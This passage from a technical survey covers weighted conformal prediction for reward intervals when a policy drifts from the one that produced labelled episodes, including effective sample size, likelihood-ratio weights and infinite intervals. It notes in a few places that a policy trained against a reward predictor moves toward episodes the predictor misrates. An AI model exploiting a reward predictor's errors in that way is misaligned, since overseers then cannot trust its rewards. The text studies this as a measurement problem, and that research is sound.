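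The simulation favored the method, however, because the fitted outcome model and the outcomes were both normally distributed. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, reran the four-action simulation and found the method sensitive to a wrong outcome model. In another of their simulations, coverage fell below the target when they added random noise to the correct outcome distribution. This sensitivity matters for expert grades because the method depends on a good model of how likely each grade is for each action, and such a model is close to the reward predictor whose errors the operator wants to measure.

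Taufiq and colleagues also tested a graded outcome. The policy recommended one of five websites to a user, and the outcome was the site's relevance, from 0 to 4. The behaviour policy had a 0.5 probability of picking the site that a trained classifier ranked highest, and the target policies had probabilities down to 0.1. Unweighted coverage rose from 91% to 96% as the target policy moved further from the behaviour policy, while weighted coverage stayed between 89% and 91%. The shift made outcomes easier to cover in this test, and weighting removed the excess coverage.

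### Longer episodes and one-sided errors

Foffano and colleagues tested their method on inventory control, in which an agent decides each day how many items to order without knowing how many it will sell. The behaviour policy chose at random with probability 0.4 and otherwise took the optimal action. The target policies chose at random with probabilities from 0.15 to 0.65. Episodes lasted 20 or 40 steps, and the reward was the total profit.

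The usual score suits a changed policy badly because it centres the interval on what the old policy tended to earn. If the new policy earns more, the interval has to extend upwards to reach the new returns, and it extends downwards by the same amount for no benefit. The main alternative, the double-quantile score, calibrates the two ends separately and allows a miss rate of α/2 at each. The probabilities of missing at either end add up to at most α, so the guarantee still holds. Another option is to use the return itself as the score, which makes the interval run between two weighted quantiles of the old returns.

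An operator with a reward predictor could do the same by treating overrating and underrating as separate errors. When a policy trains against the predictor, most of the large errors are likely to be overratings, so calibrating the two ends separately would extend the interval further below the predicted reward than above it. But this needs more labels. At 90% coverage with equal weights, each end needs a 95% quantile, which raises the minimum for a finite interval from 9 calibration episodes to 19.

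At 20 steps, the symmetric score kept its coverage for every target policy, but the intervals grew as the two policies became more different. Calibrating the two ends of the interval separately gave better coverage with shorter intervals. Foffano and colleagues compared these methods with importance sampling quantiles, which reweight the old returns without a conformal guarantee. At 40 steps, the importance sampling method reached 90% coverage only when the two policies were nearly the same. The results are averages over 30 runs.

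The difficulty lay in estimating the ratio over starting state and return, for which they describe three approaches.

- **Simulation.** Learn the environment's dynamics, simulate many episodes under each policy, and compare how often they earn the return y. Almost no simulated episode earns exactly y, so most of the counts are zero. Foffano and colleagues report that this approach, which works for bandits, doesn't work for episodes with many steps.
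- **Grouping.** Collect the training episodes that have the same starting state and return, and average their trajectory ratios. This requires a small number of possible states and returns, and enough episodes in every group.
- **Regression.** Train a neural network to predict the trajectory ratio from the starting state and return by minimising the squared error. The best such prediction is the conditional mean, which is the ratio they need.

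Regression looks the most promising for large problems, but the trajectory ratio is hard to fit. When episodes are long and the policies differ, the ratio is close to zero for most episodes and very large for a few, so a network trained on such data mostly learns to output zero.

Grouping, the method used in the experiments, has a related problem. At the largest shift, every random action that differs from the optimal one multiplies the ratio by 0.65/0.4 = 1.625, so the largest possible ratio is about 16,000 after 20 steps and about 270 million after 40. In the paper's error bound, the number of episodes needed in each group grows with the square of the ratio's range. The bound is a worst case, and the experiments did much better than it suggests. But inventory control has only 11 possible starting stock levels, whereas a language model may start each episode from a different prompt, in which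 case no two episodes would share a starting state and could be grouped.

### Selecting episodes instead of weighting them

To avoid the ratio over rewards, an operator can try to select old episodes that resemble a sample from the new policy. Zhang and colleagues show that the selected episodes generally have the wrong mixture of actions if the operator draws an action from the new policy for each old episode and keeps the episode when that action matches the one the old policy took. Suppose the old policy chose A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the new policy chooses each with probability 0.5. Matching keeps 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the data as A episodes and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% as B episodes, so the kept episodes are still 80% A instead of the new policy's 50%.

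They solve this by drawing the action from a pseudo policy, whose probabilities are proportional to π_target/π_behaviour. In the example, the ratios are 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, so the pseudo policy chooses A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Matching now keeps 16% of the data as A episodes (0.8 × 0.2) and 16% as B episodes (0.2 × 0.8), the even split that the new policy would produce.

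Keeping only the matching episodes corrects the distribution of actions but shifts the distribution of contexts, because an episode's chance of a match depends on its context. Each kept episode therefore still needs a weight, which is the sum of π_target/π_behaviour over all the actions available in its context. This weight depends on neither the reward nor the action taken, so the method needs no outcome model or grid of candidate rewards, and it guarantees coverage for any number of episodes if the operator knows the behaviour policy.

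The method extends to several steps by drawing a pseudo action at each step and keeping only the episodes that match at every one. It also works when the only reward comes at the end, such as an expert's grade. But the number of episodes kept falls exponentially with the number of steps. In the example, 32% of episodes remain after one step and about 0.3% after five, which would leave 7 out of 2,000. In simulations with three to five steps, Zhang and colleagues generally reached the target coverage but found the method inefficient for longer episodes.

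Language models are an especially poor fit. Even if the two policies are identical, the pseudo policy is uniform over the m possible actions, so the chance of a match is 1/m. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the operator would discard all but one text in 50,000 at the first token.

Zhang and colleagues offer a version that keeps every episode and multiplies each one's weight by its chance of selection. The product is the ordinary ratio π_target/π_behaviour for the action taken. The infinite error keeps the sum of the ratios over all actions as its weight. The operator doesn't know which action the new policy will choose, so this sum in effect serves as an upper limit on the new episode's ratio. This preserves coverage but widens the intervals. In the two-step simulations, this version did much better than the one that discards episodes. Zhang and colleagues also repeat the random selection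 up to 100 times and combine the intervals, so that the result depends less on one draw.

The largest test used an experiment on a video platform with two million daily users, where a policy decided who would see a pop-up recommending the search function. The outcome was the number of searches each person made afterwards, which was very high for a few users. At a 90% target, the four versions of the method had coverage between 89.6% and 91.0%. The company knew the behaviour policy because it had run the experiment, but each episode had only one decision.

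*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) uses a simpler selection rule, rejection sampling. It keeps each episode with probability w/B, where B is the largest possible action ratio. The kept episodes are independent draws from the target policy's distribution of contexts and rewards, so they need no weights. On average, a fraction 1/B of the episodes is kept, which is 40% in the example, where B is 2.5. If the policy had not changed, B would be 1 and every episode would be kept.

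Because the kept episodes behave like fresh data, Wan and colleagues can control training-conditional coverage, which is the coverage of intervals built from one particular data set. Their intervals are probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that this coverage reaches the target with a confidence the operator chooses. They set the threshold using the binomial distribution, which gives the number of calibration errors that may exceed it. For 90% coverage with 90% confidence, a finite interval needs at least 22 kept calibration episodes, since 0.9^22 is just below 0.1. If the largest ratio were 20, keeping 22 episodes would take about 440 labelled episodes.

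In Wan and colleagues' simulation with continuous actions, the outcomes came from a mixture of two normal distributions. Taufiq and colleagues' method, which modeled outcomes with a single normal, generally missed its 80% coverage target, while both versions of rejection sampling usually met theirs. Raising the confidence to 99% made the intervals only moderately longer. Rejection sampling requires a bounded ratio, which held here because the new policy's actions were more concentrated than the old policy's. If they had been more spread out, the ratio would have had no upper limit. Wan and colleagues leave multi-step episodes to future work.

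### Weighting short segments

For long episodes, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, shorten the product itself. They want an interval for the discounted return, a sum of rewards in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its value, for some γ below 1. The sum never ends, so nobody can observe it in full. They take a segment of k steps from an old episode and complete it with a guess:

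pseudo-return = R_0 + γR_1 + … + γ^(k−1) R_{k−1} + γ^k × G,

where R_0, …, R_{k−1} are the observed rewards and G is a random draw from a learned model of the return from the state the segment ends in. The score is the absolute difference between this pseudo-return and the predicted return.

A segment's weight is the product of only k action ratios and one ratio that corrects for where in an episode the segment began. The new episode has not happened, so its segment has no known weight to use in a weighted quantile. Gan and colleagues instead draw segments at random in proportion to their weights, compute an ordinary quantile, repeat this many times and combine the intervals. This leaves out the infinite error that a weighted quantile would assign to the new segment, so the interval is finite even when a handful of segments carry nearly all the weight, and the operator gets no warning that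 they do.

Their theorem shows what the choice of k does. With many calibration episodes, coverage is at least

1 − α − (half the average absolute error of the weights) − √(2Lγ^k D).

Here L is an upper bound on the density of the return, and D is the average distance probability would have to move to turn the learned return distribution into the true one. A larger k reduces the last term, because less of the pseudo-return comes from the model, but it also adds factors to the weight, which makes the weight more variable and harder to estimate. At k = 1 the method relies heavily on the return model, and when k equals the episode length it uses the full trajectory ratio.

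A simulation with two states and γ = 0.8 shows the trade-off. The policy shift was small. It raised the probability of leaving one state from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowered the probability of leaving the other from 0.8 to 0.7. At a 90% target, coverage was 87% with k = 1, 91% with k = 2 and 94% with k = 8, while the average interval length grew from 7.57 to 8.13 to 9.26. Gan and colleagues recommend a k of 2 or 3 for this problem but give no general rule for choosing it.

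They also report better coverage and shorter intervals than Foffano and colleagues' method on episodes of 20 steps. But in this comparison they estimated the ratio over starting state and return by linear regression, which is a crude way to estimate such a skewed ratio, so the result probably understates how well the older method can perform.

Segments help only if some rewards arrive before the end. An expert who grades a finished story gives one reward at the end, so a segment from the middle contains none. That segment's pseudo-return would consist entirely of the model's guess, and calibrating on it would compare the model's predictions with its own guesses. To use this method, an operator would need the expert to grade individual steps, such as the lines of a proof, and accept the sum of those grades as the reward.

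## How policy drift shrinks the effective sample size

Weighting restores average coverage after the policy changes, but it lowers the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative. When the weights are likelihood ratios over whole trajectories, a modest policy change at each step can reduce the effective sample size from hundreds to a handful.

### Kish's formula

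The usual formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. Suppose each calibration episode i has a value g_i, and the operator averages these values with the shares p_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n):

weighted mean = p_1 g_1 + … + p_n g_n.

For conformal prediction, g_i is 1 if the episode's error is below some threshold and 0 otherwise. The weighted mean of g_i is then the estimated coverage at that threshold, so noise in this mean makes the coverage of the final intervals noisy.

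If the values are independent, have the same variance V and are unrelated to the weights, the variance of the weighted mean is (p_1² + … + p_n²) × V. An ordinary mean of m values has variance V/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

n_eff = 1 / (p_1² + … + p_n²) = (w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²).

The result is n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. In the earlier example with nine calibration episodes, the weights add up to 8.6 and their squares to 15.4, so the effective sample size is 8.6²/15.4, or about 4.8. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) applies the same formula to weighted conformal methods for detecting anomalies with little data.

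For large n, the formula depends only on how far the policy has drifted. We can write it as

n_eff = n × (average weight)² / (average squared weight).

As n grows, the average weight approaches 1, because a likelihood ratio has mean 1 under the behaviour policy. The average squared weight approaches E_behaviour[w²]. The chi-squared divergence is the mean squared distance of the ratio from 1, and expanding the square gives

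χ² = E_behaviour[(w − 1)²] = E_behaviour[w²] − 1.

Therefore

n_eff ≈ n / (1 + χ²).

When hard episodes rise from 10% to 50% of a policy's output, the mean squared ratio is 0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.556² = 2.78, so 100 labelled episodes have an effective sample size of about 36. In the earlier example of the agent that checks its sources, the effective sample size is 54% of the actual sample size with the trajectory ratio and 74% with the smoother ratio given the grade.

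### What the formula leaves out

Kish's formula uses only the weights, so shuffling the prediction errors among the episodes would not change its result. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the formula to study language-model training, states the condition that the values and the weights should be only weakly correlated. This condition is doubtful for reward intervals, because a policy that trains against a reward predictor tends to move towards episodes on which the predictor is wrong.

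The size of the mistake is easy to work out. For large n, the variance of the estimated coverage is about

E_behaviour[w² × (g − c)²] / n,

where c is the true coverage under the target policy. Kish's formula amounts to replacing this with E_behaviour[w²] × c(1 − c) / n.

In the example where hard episodes rise from 10% to 50%, a threshold with 90% coverage under the new policy could miss only hard episodes, covering 80% of them and every ordinary one. The exact variance would then be 0.428/n, compared with Kish's 0.25/n, and 100 labelled episodes from the old policy would be worth 21 fresh ones rather than 36. If the threshold missed only ordinary episodes, the variance would be 0.072/n, and the 100 old episodes would be worth about 125 fresh ones, because the old policy produces more of the ordinary episodes where misses occur.

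Drift towards the predictor's mistakes resembles the first case, so Kish's formula will probably overestimate the effective sample size. It also overestimates it when the calibration episodes depend on each other, as several stories from one prompt do.

### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues also used their airfoil experiment to test whether the formula describes conformal intervals in practice. In each of 5,000 trials, they randomly split the measurements, using a quarter to fit the regression, a quarter (about 376 points) for calibration and half for testing. They then created a shifted test set by sampling the test half with replacement, using probabilities proportional to exp(x_5 − x_1), where x_1 is the logarithm of the sound's frequency and x_5 is the logarithm of the thickness of the slowed air next to the wing.

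| Intervals | Test points | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | not shifted | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, exact ratios | shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, ratios from logistic regression | shifted | 91.0% |
| Weighted, ratios from a random forest | shifted | 91.0% |

Weighting corrected average coverage, but coverage varied more from trial to trial than it did without a shift. To test whether the smaller effective sample size, n_eff, could explain this, Tibshirani and colleagues calculated n_eff in each trial, picked that many calibration points at random, and ran the unweighted method with them on the unshifted test set. The spread of coverage closely matched that of the weighted method.

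This is consistent with the earlier formula for training-conditional coverage. For 90% intervals, the formula gives coverage a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points with 376 equally weighted points, and 3.0 if weighting reduces them to the equivalent of 99.

The match is encouraging because the errors and weights were somewhat related. Otherwise, the shift would not have reduced unweighted coverage to 82.2%. Kish's formula evidently remains accurate under some correlation, although a policy in training would probably produce a stronger one.

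A shift can lengthen prediction intervals by more than the drop in effective sample size explains. Tibshirani and colleagues found that weighted intervals were longer than unweighted intervals built from the same effective number of points. They had fitted the regression to unshifted data without adjusting for the shift, so it was less suited to the shifted points. A reward predictor has the same problem after the policy drifts, and more calibration labels would not reduce its errors.

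For the runs with estimated ratios, they trained a classifier to tell the calibration inputs from the shifted test inputs. Its odds that an input came from the shifted set are proportional to the likelihood ratio. Logistic regression had an advantage because it assumes the log ratio is a linear function of the inputs, which was true in these runs. The random forest made no such assumption, but in about 2% of cases it gave a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so they restricted its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. With both classifiers, coverage varied only slightly more than with exact ratios. The forest's intervals varied more in length, and some were much longer. Even when there was no shift, the forest's estimated weights were uneven enough to make coverage vary a little more, so errors in the ratios can reduce the effective sample size by themselves.

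*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (Jonkers et al., 2024) repeats the airfoil set-up with 1,000 splits and 80% intervals taken from full predictive distributions, and adds 1,000 trials on synthetic data with four independent normal inputs. In both cases, coverage fell below the target without weighting, and weighting restored it. The weighted coverage varied about as much as coverage from an unweighted calibration set of size n_eff. The synthetic shift multiplied the inputs' density by an exponential function with coefficients of size 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. For normal inputs, the mean squared ratio is then exp(1² + 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.1²) = 3.75, so the effective sample size was about 27% of the nominal size.

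### Why long episodes lose the most

The airfoil ratio depended on one input vector, while a trajectory ratio is the product of one ratio for every action. Let ρ_t be the ratio for the action at step t. If its mean square under the behaviour policy is m in every state, then

E_behaviour[ρ_1² × … × ρ_T²] = m × E_behaviour[ρ_1² × … × ρ_{T−1}²] = … = m^T.

Each equality averages over the last remaining action while holding the earlier ones fixed. The source-checking agent made two decisions, each with a mean squared ratio of 1.36, so the mean square of its trajectory ratio is 1.36² ≈ 1.85. When each of T decisions has a mean squared ratio of m, the effective fraction of the sample is 1/m^T, which shrinks exponentially with episode length. Steps at which the policy has not changed contribute a factor of 1, so they do not reduce the effective sample size.

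Consider an agent like the one in Foffano and colleagues' inventory experiments, but with ten possible actions at each step. The agent picks uniformly from all ten with a probability called the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best (the greedy action). Suppose training lowers the exploration rate from 0.4 to 0.2.

| Action | Old probability | New probability | Ratio |
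|---|---|---|---|
| greedy | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1.281 |
| each of the other nine | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The mean squared ratio for one step is

0.64 × 1.281² + 9 × 0.04 × 0.5² = 1.1406.

A single decision therefore costs only about 12% of the sample. Over a whole episode, the cost compounds.

| Steps | Mean squared trajectory ratio | What 50 episodes are worth | Episodes needed to be worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
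| 1 | 1.14 | 43.8 | 57 |
| 5 | 1.93 | 25.9 | 97 |
| 10 | 3.73 | 13.4 | 186 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 3.6 | 695 |
| 40 | 193 | 0.26 | about 9,650 |

A real sample cannot have an effective sample size of 0.26. Kish's formula never gives less than 1, because the square of a sum of positive weights is at least the sum of their squares. The approximation n/(1 + χ²) assumes that n is large, and 50 is not large compared with 193. With so few episodes, the value calculated from the sample is also unreliable and often too high.

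The large weights come from episodes with few non-greedy actions, which are rare in the old data. Over 40 steps, the old policy takes about 14 non-greedy actions on average and the new one about 7. An old episode with 14 non-greedy actions has a trajectory ratio of 0.04. Because the mean ratio is 1, a few episodes must have large ratios to offset the many small ones. The largest possible ratio, for an episode with no non-greedy actions, is about 20,000, and the old policy produces such an episode about once in 57 million runs. Episodes with seven or fewer non-greedy actions make up 57% of the new policy's episodes but 0.9% of the old policy's, so a set of 50 labelled episodes from the old policy would most likely contain none.

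The direction of the change also matters. If the exploration rate rose from 0.2 to 0.4 instead, the mean squared ratio would be 1.22 per step, 53 over 20 steps and about 2,800 over 40. Old data are a poorer guide to a policy that takes rare actions more often than to one that takes them less often. Reinforcement learning usually makes a policy less random, which shrinks the effective sample size less, but it can also make particular actions common that the old policy almost never took. In the extreme case, if the old policy chose uniformly among ten actions and the new policy always takes one particular action, the mean squared ratio is 10 per step and 10^20 over 20 steps.

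The loss can be severe in medical data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used reinforcement learning on stroke patients' records to find a treatment policy, then weighted each patient by the product of the likelihood ratios over their sequence of treatments. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10^14, and the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the 44,894 patients.

### The lognormal approximation

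The operator cannot compute the mean squared ratio exactly for a language model, because that would require listing every text. But the logarithm of a trajectory ratio is a sum over many steps, which suggests treating it as approximately normal. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) give the derivation in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

1. Suppose that log w is normal under the behaviour policy, with mean μ and variance σ².
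2. The mean of w is then exp(μ + σ²/2). It must equal 1, so μ = −σ²/2.
3. The mean of w² is exp(2μ + 2σ²), which is therefore exp(σ²).
4. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the behaviour policy to the target policy is the average of log(p_behaviour/p_target) over the behaviour policy's episodes. This is −μ, or σ²/2.

Combining the last two steps gives

n_eff / n ≈ exp(−σ²) = exp(−2 KL).

KL divergence, measured here in nats (natural-log units), adds up over the steps of an episode. The effective sample size halves when the total reaches (log 2)/2, or about 0.35 nats. A 1,000-word story has roughly 1,300 tokens, so to lose no more than half the sample, the average divergence per token must stay below about 0.0003 nats.

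The lognormal approximation works best when each step changes the weight only slightly. In the ten-action example, the KL divergence is 0.091 nats per step, or 3.64 over 40 steps. The lognormal formula then gives an effective fraction of about 1 in 1,440, while the exact answer is 1 in 193. The formula underestimates the fraction because a single step can halve the weight but raise it by only 28%, so the log ratio has a longer lower tail than a normal distribution.

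Longer episodes don't fix this. As they grow, the distribution of the log ratio becomes closer to normal in the middle, but the mean squared ratio depends on rare episodes far out in the upper tail. Li and colleagues give the correction:

log E_behaviour[w²] = −2μ + (2/3)κ_3 + (1/2)κ_4 + …,

where κ_3 and κ_4, the third and fourth cumulants of the log ratio, measure its skewness and the heaviness of its tails. If the steps are independent, these terms grow in proportion to the number of steps, just as the main term does. Positive values make the effective sample size smaller than the lognormal formula predicts.

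A weaker limit holds without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Averaging w² over the behaviour policy is the same as averaging w over the target policy, and by Jensen's inequality

E_target[w] ≥ exp(E_target[log w]).

The exponent on the right is the KL divergence from the target policy to the behaviour policy. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore gives n/exp(KL) as an upper bound on the effective sample size. In the 40-step example, the divergence is 3.14 nats, so the effective sample size is at most 1/23 of n. The true fraction is far smaller, but the bound can still show that a sample is too small. If the divergence over a whole text is 10 nats, 22,000 labelled texts give an effective sample size of at most one.

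### Gaussian policies and infinite second moments

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a large effective sample size. The clearest example is a policy with continuous actions, such as a robot's motor commands, which it draws from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Let the behaviour policy have variance σ_b² and the target policy σ_t², and let their means differ by d. The mean squared ratio is the integral of the target density squared divided by the behaviour density. In the exponent of that expression, the coefficient of the squared action is

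1/(2σ_b²) − 1/σ_t².

The integral is finite only if this coefficient is negative, which requires σ_t² < 2σ_b². In that case,

E_behaviour[w²] = σ_b² / (σ_t × √(2σ_b² − σ_t²)) × exp(d² / (2σ_b² − σ_t²)).

If the variances are equal, only the exponential, exp(d²/σ_b²), remains. The log ratio is then exactly normal, so the lognormal formula is also exact. Moving the mean by one standard deviation reduces the effective sample size to 37% of the actual sample size, and moving it by two reduces it to 1.8%.

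If the means are equal, the result depends only on the ratio of the variances.

| Target variance / behaviour variance | Mean squared ratio | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 87% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 87% |
| 1.9 | 2.29 | 44% |
| 1.99 | 7.09 | 14% |
| 2 or more | infinite | 0% |

When the target variance reaches twice the behaviour variance, the second moment of the likelihood ratio is infinite, although the KL divergence from the target policy to the behaviour policy is only 0.15 nats. The behaviour policy almost never takes actions far from the mean, and the target policy takes them so much more often that their squared ratios grow at least as fast as their probabilities under the behaviour policy shrink. Any set of episodes still has an effective sample size of at least 1, but as the operator adds episodes, that size approaches zero as a fraction of the total.

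The coverage guarantee holds even if the likelihood ratio has an infinite second moment, because it requires only that the ratio be known exactly. For a language model that samples from its whole vocabulary, the second moment is finite, but a token that was very rare under the old policy can still produce an enormous squared ratio.

### Measurements from language models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 measure these ratios during language model training, though none uses them for reward intervals. They study asynchronous training, in which one copy of the model generates texts while another learns from them. The learning copy is updated in the meantime, so the texts come from an older policy, and the training method reweights them by likelihood ratios.

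Huang and colleagues calculated the effective sample size from whole-response ratios, which a reward interval for a finished text would also need. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with responses from policies up to ten updates old. The effective fraction declined and then collapsed, after which the KL divergence between the two copies rose steeply and accuracy dropped sharply. They saw the same sequence with a smaller model on school-level problems. *RAPID* (2025) found, with small language models, that clipping the weights was crucial to keep the product of token ratios over a whole response from becoming extremely large.

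Li and colleagues give more precise numbers, but for single tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, while a frozen copy of the initial model generated the responses. The effective fraction of the token ratios fell below one half at the 11th update, when the KL divergence was 0.15 nats per token. The lognormal formula predicts this drop at 0.35 nats, which the model would have reached three updates later. The formula was too optimistic in this case because the ratios had a heavy upper tail.

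A token-level effective sample size of one half is a poor guide to the value for whole texts. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* that the token-level measure does not multiply ratios along a response, so a longer response doesn't by itself reduce it. A trajectory ratio is the product of the token ratios. For a set of 1,000-word stories, the lognormal formula puts the effective sample size at half the set when drift is about 0.0003 nats per token. Li and colleagues measured 0.15 nats per token, more than 500 times that limit.

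Li and colleagues also summed the log ratios over each response. The size of this sum grew by about 0.7 nats per update, so it would reach about 7 nats after ten updates. The lognormal formula then gives an effective fraction of exp(−14), or less than one in a million. This is a rough extrapolation, and their learning rate was high enough to change the model quickly. Even so, a few hundred expert labels weighted by whole-text ratios would be nearly useless long before a typical training run ended.

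The effective sample size is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. In one experiment, Fakoor and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 0.6, which makes a model's choices less random, and at 1.2, which makes them more random. The software recorded the token probabilities from before the temperature adjustment, so neither the ratios nor the effective sample size reflected the change. At 0.6, training collapsed with both methods they compared.

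A change in numerical precision can shrink the effective sample size even when nobody trains the model. Li and colleagues ran one copy of a model in an 8-bit number format to speed up sampling and compared it with a 16-bit copy that had the same weights. The two differed by about 0.02 nats per token, which added up to 8.9 nats over long responses. If an operator collected expert labels on the 8-bit copy's texts and used them to build intervals for the 16-bit copy, weighting by whole-text ratios would effectively discard nearly all of the labels, even though the expert might not notice any difference between the two copies' texts.

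## When reward intervals become wide or infinite

As training moves a policy away from the one that produced the labelled episodes, the widths of the weighted intervals first become erratic, and then a growing share of new episodes get infinite intervals. The coverage guarantee still holds because an infinite interval always contains the true reward. An operator can therefore have 90% coverage on average while most intervals give no information about the reward.

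### The weight that makes an interval infinite

Let S be the sum of the calibration weights, w_1 + … + w_n. The procedure of Tibshirani and colleagues gives the weight w_new to an infinite error, so the half-width is finite only if the real errors have a total share of at least 1 − α:

S / (S + w_new) ≥ 1 − α.

Multiplying out gives αS ≥ (1 − α) × w_new. The interval is therefore infinite exactly when

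w_new > S × α / (1 − α).

*Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent condition: the interval is infinite when the new episode's share of the total weight exceeds α. In the earlier example with nine calibration episodes, α is 0.2 and S is 8.6, so the interval is infinite when the new episode's weight exceeds 8.6 × 0.25 = 2.15.

At 90% coverage the limit is S/9. If the calibration weights average one, S equals n, and the limit is about 2.2 for 20 episodes and 5.6 for 50. With 50 episodes, raising coverage to 95% lowers the limit to 2.6, and raising it to 99% lowers it to 0.5. An episode that both policies produce equally often has weight 1, so at 99% coverage even that episode gets an infinite interval. Without drift every weight is 1, and the condition for a finite interval reduces to the earlier minimum, n ≥ 1/α − 1.

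The condition for an infinite interval doesn't depend on the predictor's errors, so a predictor that agreed perfectly with the expert on every calibration episode would still get infinite intervals for new episodes whose ratios are above the limit. An operator who can compute the ratios can therefore count the infinite intervals before paying the expert for any labels.

### Why drift hits twice

The old policy seldom produces the episodes that have large ratios, so most calibration weights are small. The new policy produces those same episodes often, so the weights of new episodes tend to be large. The average weight of a new episode is the mean squared ratio under the old policy:

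E_target[w] = E_behaviour[w²] = 1 + χ².

The average calibration weight stays at 1 however far the policy drifts, while the average weight of a new episode grows with the chi-squared divergence. If the calibration weights add up to n, the average new weight is above the limit when

1 + χ² > n × α / (1 − α).

Rearranging gives

n / (1 + χ²) < 1/α − 1.

The left side is the effective sample size. As a rule of thumb, reward intervals are likely to be wide or infinite when it falls below 1/α − 1, which is 9 for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%.

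The rule concerns an average, so it can be wrong in both directions. In the example where hard episodes rise from 10% to 50% of the policy's output and have a ratio of 5, forty typical calibration episodes have an effective sample size of 14, well above 9. But any episode with a ratio above 40/9 = 4.4 gets an infinite interval, which includes every hard episode and therefore half of the new policy's output. Markov's inequality gives a safer guide. If the weights add up to n, the share of new episodes with infinite intervals is at most (1/α − 1) / n_eff, so at 90% coverage an effective sample size of 90 keeps that share to at most 10%.

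The problem fades as labels accumulate, as in the example of the agent whose exploration rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Over 20 steps, an episode's ratio depends only on its number of non-greedy actions. The ratio is 142 with none, 55 with one, 22 with two, 8.4 with three and 3.3 with four. With 50 labelled episodes, the limit on the ratio is 5.6, so every new episode with three or fewer non-greedy actions gets an infinite interval. The new policy produces such episodes 50% of the time.

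| Labelled episodes | Effective sample size | Largest weight with a finite interval | New episodes with infinite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 11 | 27% |
| 250 | 18 | 28 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 72 | 111 | 2% |

The table assumes that the weights add up to the number of episodes. This is true on average, but in a small set the sum is usually lower. Episodes with two or fewer non-greedy actions contribute 27% of the expected total weight, yet 62% of sets of 50 episodes contain none. In those sets, the weights add up to about 37 on average. If the sum falls below 30, new episodes with four non-greedy actions also get infinite intervals, which raises the share of new episodes with infinite intervals from 50% to 72%.

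The problem is worse for whole texts from a language model. An earlier extrapolation put the drift of a small model at about 7 nats per response after ten updates. If 300 labelled responses have weights that add up to 300, the limit on a new response's weight is 33, and the lognormal approximation gives infinite intervals for roughly 80% of new responses. The actual sum would almost certainly be much smaller than 300, so the share of infinite intervals would be higher.

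### When one episode sets the width

A finite interval can still depend almost entirely on one label. The errors larger than the weighted quantile q have, by definition, a total share of at most α. If one episode's share exceeds α, its error cannot be among them, so q is at least as large as that error. The interval is infinite when the infinite error itself has a share above α. This is why the half-width was 0.9 in the nine-episode example.

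In the 20-step exploration example, about 38% of sets of 50 episodes contain at least one episode with two or fewer non-greedy actions. Such an episode has a weight of at least 22. If there is only one in the set, the other 49 episodes have a combined weight of about 36 on average, so this one episode has more than a third of the total weight. If grades run from 0 to 100 and the predictor were off by 40 points on that episode, every interval would extend at least 40 points on either side of the prediction, even if the other 49 errors were all below 5.

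A heavy episode with a small error lowers the threshold q, but this effect is weaker. At 90% coverage, q falls roughly where 0.1 times the weight of the covered episodes equals 0.9 times the weight of the missed ones. A missed episode therefore counts nine times as much toward raising q as an equally heavy covered episode counts toward lowering it. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, finds the same asymmetry. When the largest ratio is high, guarding against excess coverage takes many more labels than guarding against a shortfall. But when a single episode has more than 90% of the weight, q equals that episode's error exactly, so a tiny error produces tiny intervals.

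### Infinite intervals on a bounded scale

Expert grades usually have a minimum and a maximum, so an infinite interval covers the whole scale, such as 0 to 100 for a story or all three marks for a proof graded 0, 0.5 or 1. Replacing the infinite error with the largest error the scale allows does not make the interval more informative, because it still excludes no grade. An interval with a large finite half-width can also cover the whole scale.

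The bound makes the failure easier to overlook, because the average width stays finite. Suppose half the new stories get an interval of 8 points on either side and the other half get the whole scale. The average width is 58 points, which describes neither half. It is more informative to report the share of intervals that cover the whole scale and, separately, the average width of the others.

### Could a better method avoid them?

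Another method can produce shorter intervals than the best weighted conformal method only by making stronger assumptions or giving a weaker guarantee. In *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Li (2026) considers every method that keeps its coverage for all weighted exchangeable data with the given ratios. Among these methods, weighted conformal prediction with a particular score and a randomised threshold has the smallest expected length under the target policy, for any number of calibration episodes. If rewards are unbounded and new episodes have any chance of exceeding the weight limit, every method in the class has infinite expected length.

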